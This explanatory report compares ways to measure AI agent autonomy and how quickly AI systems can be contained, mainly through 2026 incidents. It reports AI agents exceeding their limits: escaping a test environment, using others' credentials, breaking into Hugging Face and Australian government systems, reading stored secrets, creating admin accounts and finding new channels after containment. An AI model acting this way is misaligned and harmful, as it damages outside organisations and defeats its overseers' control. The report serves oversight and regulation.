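For decades, engineers have ranked machines by how independently they work, starting with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The best-known descendant, the levels of driving automation, shows that regulators can use such a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role.

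| Level | The user is | How work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | A collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | A consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | An approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
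| 5 | An observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from ability. The same agent, with the same tools, could write a report on the economy at any of the five levels of autonomy. It might suggest searches while the user does the research, or it might deliver the finished report without asking the user anything. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on tools. An agent that runs all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

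Under one proposal, an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" for agents. A developer would submit its agent with evidence that it never works above, say, level 3 autonomy, and the body would test the claim. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so adding a tool that can change a database would require a new one. This ties the measure to a particular agent, which a time horizon doesn't do, but developers who update their agents every week would need a lot of certificates.

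Feng and colleagues' proposed test doesn't fit their own definition very well. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. If not, the user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. But an agent too weak to pass alone would get a low level even if its developer had given users no way to intervene. Regulators should worry about such an agent because it has a lot of freedom and little ability. Feng and colleagues describe the test as an early idea and don't report whether different people would assign the same level to the same agent.

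Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. Level 3 therefore means an equal partnership on Morris and colleagues' scale and an agent in charge on Feng and colleagues' scale. The survey also repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although researchers using Feng and colleagues' scale have put several commercial products at level 5.

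A number whose meaning depends on the scale isn't ready to be written into law, but companies need some scale to start with. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, has adopted the scale by Feng and colleagues, with stricter controls at higher levels. If others do the same, that scale may become standard by habit, much as banks' form for reporting derivatives became a fixed unit because everyone had to use it.

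### Reading autonomy from the code

An inspector could also read the code that runs an agent without starting the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Reading the code costs little and can't cause an accident during testing.

They rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact, through the actions an agent can take and the environment it works in. The other three concern oversight, through how freely several agents interact, whether they consult a person, and whether a person can see what they are doing. Some ratings follow almost directly from a setting, such as AutoGen's option to make an agent ask for human input always, only before it ends, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest rating for consultation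 because they never consult the user.

Three researchers scored every application, and the study reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa. This statistic is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If raters agreed 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

| Attribute | Agreement (kappa) |
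|---|---|
| How agents interact | 0.67 |
| Whether they consult a person | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Whether a person can see what they do | 0.47 |
| Actions they can take | 0.30 |
| All five together | 0.64 |

The raters agreed least about actions, which matter most for a measure of tool access. Developers often add their own tools to the framework, so the possible actions were hard to find in the code. The low kappa may also understate how much the raters agreed, because eight of the ten applications ended up with the highest rating for actions, and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply when almost everything belongs in one class. Ten applications are too few to tell whether it does.

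Code also doesn't show what happens when an agent is used. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways to find information is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They answer that it depends on what people are approving, which the setting in the code doesn't show. An inspector also needs access to the code, which most commercial developers keep secret.

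### What developers publish

If developers published their agents' permissions and test results, a regulator could start from those documents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They used only public sources and asked the companies to correct mistakes, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

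| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Shows users a detailed record of its actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Limits the permissions and range of its tools | 8 |
| Has a safety report on the agent itself, not only the model | 4 |
| Documents testing by a third party | 3 |
| Publishes no results of internal safety tests | 25 |

Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. An empty entry means that the researchers found no public information, so a company may well run tests that it doesn't publish. Agents sold to other businesses had the most gaps, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had found a similar imbalance, with plenty of information on what agents could do and little on safety.

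Staufer and colleagues assigned the autonomy levels themselves, using Feng and colleagues' scale, so the Index can't show how many developers publish their own. Most products covered a range of levels. An ordinary chat might be at level 1, while a long research task in the same product runs at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's agents for businesses are at levels 1 to 3 while the customer designs them, and at level 5 once events such as a database change trigger them automatically.

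A second reviewer checked all 1,350 entries, and the reviewers had to resolve discrepancies in 37, or about 3%. That rate is low, but many entries are simple facts such as a release date, so it doesn't show how well people agree on autonomy levels.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop large models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. New questions and new companies may explain part of the fall, but several companies in both editions also dropped, including OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29. Information about how people use the models was among the scarcest.

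One of the 100 questions covers which agent protocols, such as MCP, a model supports. None covers autonomy levels or tool permissions, so IBM's score of 95, the highest ever, gives little information about its agents. A company could in principle score 100 without disclosing how much freedom any of its agents has. Companies are steered towards disclosing what an index covers, so adding two or three questions about agents would be an easy improvement.

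### Who holds the records

Even a willing developer couldn't report everything, because several companies usually stand between a model and the work it does.

| Who | What they can see | What they often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Each tool call and the text around it | Which calls belong to one task, and whether a person checks the result later |
| Builder of the application | The harness, and whole sessions in its own product | The inside of the model, and everything a customer connects |
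| Customer | The accounts the agent uses and the staff who supervise it | The inside of the model, and tools that employees add themselves |
| Operator of the website or service the agent acts on | The requests that arrive | Whether an agent or a person sent them |

Companies that do more than one of these jobs can observe more of what agents do. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish because it builds both the model and the application. But it has no reliable way to link the separate requests that other companies' agents send through its API, so it can't measure how long those agents work alone.

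Customers don't know everything about their own agents either. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found no single enforced way for an application to declare which servers it can reach. Employees can add a server to an individual project. The detector evaluated in *Detecting Shadow AI* misses those servers because its catalogue covers only the configuration files in the user's profile. Any list of granted tools also leaves out what an agent reaches without permission.

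Website operators have the least information about these agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents have no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI, and six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify where they came from.

A regulator could ask all four groups to report, but the same payment might then appear in four sets of records, much as a bank's cleared swap appears twice in its notional amount. Removing the duplicates would require an identifier that stays with the agent from the model to the website. Signed requests are a step toward this, but they also make it easier to trace what people do with their agents, so the identifier would need its own privacy rules.

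The builder of the application is probably the best company to ask first. It knows the approval settings and can see whole sessions, and there are far fewer builders than customers. When a customer assembles its own agent from a model and public tools, the customer is the builder and would have to do the reporting.

### Logs, tools and levels against the four tests

| Measure | Fixed unit? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to move without real change? | Does it track what it stands for? |
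|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of unattended turns | Minutes, but the choice of percentile decides the result | No | No; a faster model shortens them | Poorly |
| Share of sessions with automatic approval | Yes, within one product | No | No; a new default or a wave of new users is enough | Fairly well |
| Count of tools | Yes, but tools are very unequal | Yes for public tools, no for private ones | No; one general tool can replace many | Poorly without weights |
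| Level of autonomy | No; scales conflict | Partly, with access to the code or the agent | Fairly, if a certificate covers one exact setup | Well for how the developer designed the agent, less well for how people use it |

A combination of these records might work better than any one alone. A regulator could ask builders what share of an agent's actions are both irreversible and not approved by a person. Anthropic published these two figures separately, reporting that 0.8% of calls were irreversible and at least 27% lacked human involvement. If the two were unrelated, about 0.2% of calls would fit both descriptions. They are probably related, since people tend to pay more attention to actions they can't undo, so the true share could be lower.

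The builder could lower this share by adding a confirmation prompt before each irreversible action. This would be an improvement if users read the prompts, but Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve whatever appears. A user who clicks "approve" 200 times in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each decision, and the log would still record 200 approved actions.

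## Incident reports on how long it takes to contain an AI system

Approval prompts are supposed to stop a harmful action before it happens. When an agent gets around them, the damage depends on how long people take to notice and stop it. An AI system's resolvability is how quickly and fully somebody can contain or withdraw it. Resolvability looks easier to measure than autonomy or the interpretability gap, because incident reports contain dates and time already has standard units.

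Some of these dates became public in 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during training or tests. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of two models, one of them a research prototype it never intended to release. Agents running on these models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems.

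In June another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* covers a similar breach at the parks service of New South Wales. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency. OpenAI has described a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers by OpenAI's models.

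| Incident (2026) | First unwanted act | Who noticed, and when | Containment | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, 13 to 16 July; OpenAI, 19 to 20 July | First measures on 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | – | 10 September |
| OpenAI agent at the New South Wales parks service | June | OpenAI, 29 September | – | 1 October |
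| OpenAI models in a UK test | – | AI Security Institute, 28 July | Within about an hour | – |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | – | – | Public disclosure on 30 July |

### When the clock starts

The first column depends on the choice of starting point. The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days later. But OpenAI's agents had been exceeding their limits since the spring, and several other starting points could also be taken from the company's technical report.

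| Possible start | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| 20 April: agents first leave a file of their own on an internal server | 91 |
| 26 May: agents first write to an outside platform, using other people's credentials | 55 |
| 26 June: agents gain administrator access to the internal server | 24 |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet again after a repair | 12 |
| 11 July: agents obtain data from Hugging Face's production systems | 9 |

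20 April is probably too early a starting point, because a stray file on a server is not really an emergency. The best starting point may be 26 May, because the agents were then acting on Hugging Face's platform without permission. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July attack.

The date of detection is also unclear. An internal team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which the staff on call traced to the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop. Two more alarms followed, on 5 July and 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

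OpenAI detected the behaviour almost at once if detection means that somebody saw it, but took about eight weeks if detection means that somebody with the power to stop the agents understood what was happening. The second definition is more useful for judging the danger, but it depends on what people understood at the time, which is harder to establish than when an alarm went off.

### When the clock stops

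OpenAI took the compromised server offline, built a replacement and revoked the agents' credentials. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed the problem was fixed and resumed training. The new server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later.

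A regulator that stopped measuring on 6 July would have recorded a containment time of about a day, even though the attack on Hugging Face came later. Regulators could avoid this by counting a containment only if it lasts, for example, 30 days. If it failed sooner, they would keep measuring from the original act.

The final response was faster, but still slow compared with the agents. The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 UTC. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems and created a new administrator account.

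The AI Security Institute took about an hour to get from detection to containment, although its test was presumably much smaller. The difference of a few hours matters because agents work quickly. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports roughly 17,600 attacker actions at Hugging Face. Over the five days that Hugging Face counted, that averages nearly 150 an hour.

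### Telling the people affected

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell the Australian government, or 83 days in all. It sent the email to a public address for security tips. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare first read it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email.

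*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was "deeply disappointed" by OpenAI's delay in telling the government, which is also investigating why its own systems didn't detect the breach. The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. But the agency's staff only began checking the weakness on 14 September, so an attacker could probably have used it during the 29 days when OpenAI knew and the government didn't.

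OpenAI reported the parks service breach within about two days of learning of it, but the agent had acted in June, so the breach was at least 93 days old by then. OpenAI would probably have complied with a rule requiring notice within 48 hours of discovery in the parks case and broken it in the Medicare case, even though the parks service waited longer to find out.

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He credited this monitoring with a 48-hour notice to New South Wales. If he meant the parks case, live monitoring can't have caught the act, because OpenAI learned of it three months later.

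Australia plans to make reporting compulsory. Until now, OpenAI and Anthropic have decided for themselves whether to notify anyone, and both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Infobae notes that the government's announcement sets no deadline and doesn't define when a model is out of control.

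If the deadline for reporting a breach starts when a company discovers it, the company has a reason not to search its old records. Starting the deadline at the breach itself is worse, because the report of any old breach would already be late. The government could start the deadline at discovery and also require companies to review their records on a fixed schedule. It should then publish both the time from breach to discovery and the time from discovery to report, so that readers can see when a company reported a breach quickly but took a long time to find it.

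### Reach beyond the recorded access

OpenAI had disabled internet access for some of its test tasks and meant most agents to stay isolated from one another. It gave the agents access to an internal package server so they could install software. If a regulator had asked for a list of outside systems that agents on such a task could use, OpenAI could honestly have answered that there were none.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of a cluster there and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other public services. The Medicare agent was supposed to read public web pages, but it accessed internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server.

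This is a more serious problem for a count of tools than the difficulty of weighting them. A bank's notional amount can mislead, but a bank doesn't hold contracts it never signed, whereas an agent that can find weaknesses in software can gain access that nobody granted. Recorded permissions limit more capable models less, so the count is least reliable for the models a regulator would worry about most.

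A regulator could improve the count by including whatever each connected system can reach. OpenAI's package server had a route to the internet, so the improved count would have been above zero before the incident. A regulator could also compare the declared list with network records. If a developer declared three systems and the records showed eight, the five undeclared ones would be a fairly objective sign of poor containment.

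Even the actual reach of an AI system can be hard to establish afterwards. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the agents' contact with three other government sites "entirely normal". Cybernews cites a later report by the broadcaster ABC that hundreds of agents had tried for almost a week to get data from one of those sites. Cybernews also says the Medicare agent retrieved credentials, while OpenAI told the government by email that there was no evidence of that.

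### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI withdrew the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. By 23 July it had a report that everything running on models from the same family was shut down, and it locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version. Measured from 20 July, the withdrawal took three, five or nine days, depending on which of these dates counts as the end.

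This was an easy case to contain, since only a small number of OpenAI's own staff used the model. Even so, an OpenAI security engineer quoted in Fortune (2026) said that, as part of the wider response, the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. OpenAI had tested it with reduced safeguards. The company said the incident didn't affect the availability of its products, so it evidently didn't withdraw the public version. The case therefore can't show how long it would take to withdraw a model that companies rely on.

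A developer can probably stop a model on its own servers from accepting new requests within minutes, but replacing the model takes much longer. If a customer needs three weeks to test another model, withdrawing the old one in an hour leaves that customer without a working system for three weeks. A developer that knows this will hesitate to switch a model off. A regulator would therefore need to know both how long it takes to stop the model and how long its users need before they can work without it.

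Some of the damage is also permanent. OpenAI and Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, delete accounts and rebuild servers, but they couldn't make copied code private again. One agent had put data from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the internal server and used it to regain administrator access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models.

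### Weights that anyone can download

OpenAI could cut off access to its research model because it held all the copies, but it still overlooked one for six days. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the files, run them on their own computers without an internet connection, or train them further and pass on the result under another name. Requests to these copies don't go through the developer's servers, so the developer can't refuse them.

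The developer can delete its own download page, ask hosting sites to do the same and change the licence for later users, but none of this erases existing copies. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when asked. The other 1,000 copies still work as well as before, and people who want to misuse the model are the least likely to delete it.

Containment time for an open-weight model has no upper limit, so it can't be used to compare open models. The main decision is whether to publish the weights at all, and the developer has to make it with the tests available at the time. Better harnesses may later make the same weights more capable, and the developer won't be able to take them back.

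A regulator that scored only resolvability would always prefer a closed model, even though outsiders can examine an open one more thoroughly. After an open model is released, defenders can still fix the systems that agents might attack. The Australian government has asked for the Medicare portal's data to be moved to a newer platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The move would help against agents from any developer.

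### Who supplies the dates

Most of these dates come from the company whose model misbehaved, though OpenAI brought in outside investigators for the Hugging Face case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises, with some redactions by the company. The period they investigated, 26 June to 13 July, ended before the alarm of 19 July, so OpenAI remains the main source for how long the final containment took.

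METR, where two of the three investigators work, has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Those facts include dates, so a regulator could probably get the dates checked quickly if investigators had access to the logs.

A bigger problem is that the averages leave out incidents that nobody detected. If companies found five of ten breaches after an average of 50 days and never found the others, the published average would be 50 days. Recent figures also look better than they should, because recent breaches that will take a long time to find aren't in the record yet.

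A company that searches thoroughly will also appear to have more incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of test and training runs. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian parliament that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Anthropic's models may have behaved better on those sites, but the results aren't comparable because the two companies searched different kinds of records.

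Some incidents have no known source. Digital Trends' *OpenAI reveals another Australian government data breach caused by its AI agent* mentions an apparently failed attempt to get into Library and Archives Canada. Researchers thought it resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents, but there is no proof that they were responsible.

### Shutdown plans

The response protocol that OpenAI is adding after the Hugging Face attack is the closest thing in these incidents to a bank's living will. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause or terminate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. These rules address what went wrong on 27 June, when the people on call saw the activity and let the test continue.

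A full shutdown plan would also have to cover an orderly withdrawal, listing every copy of the weights, every model derived from them and every account that agents can use, and explaining how customers would carry on. The copy that OpenAI overlooked suggests that the list alone would be useful. The developer would have to keep the list current, which is more work for a research laboratory that constantly saves new versions of its models.

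A regulator could then run drills, planting a harmless but forbidden action in a developer's environment without warning and measuring how long staff took to notice it, stop every copy of the model and contact the right person at the affected organisation. Some drills should take place on a weekend, since all three alarms in OpenAI's report did, judging by the dates it gives.

In a drill, unlike in a real incident, the regulator would know exactly when each planted action began and which ones the developer missed. If a developer detected only six of ten planted actions, it would have to report the four failures along with its average time for the other six. The developer could improve its result by hiring more people or building better alarms, which would also help in a real incident.

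The planted action wouldn't resist containment, however. OpenAI's agents found a new way to communicate within days of losing the old one, and a drill that ends when staff press the stop button can't measure how long containment would hold against such agents.
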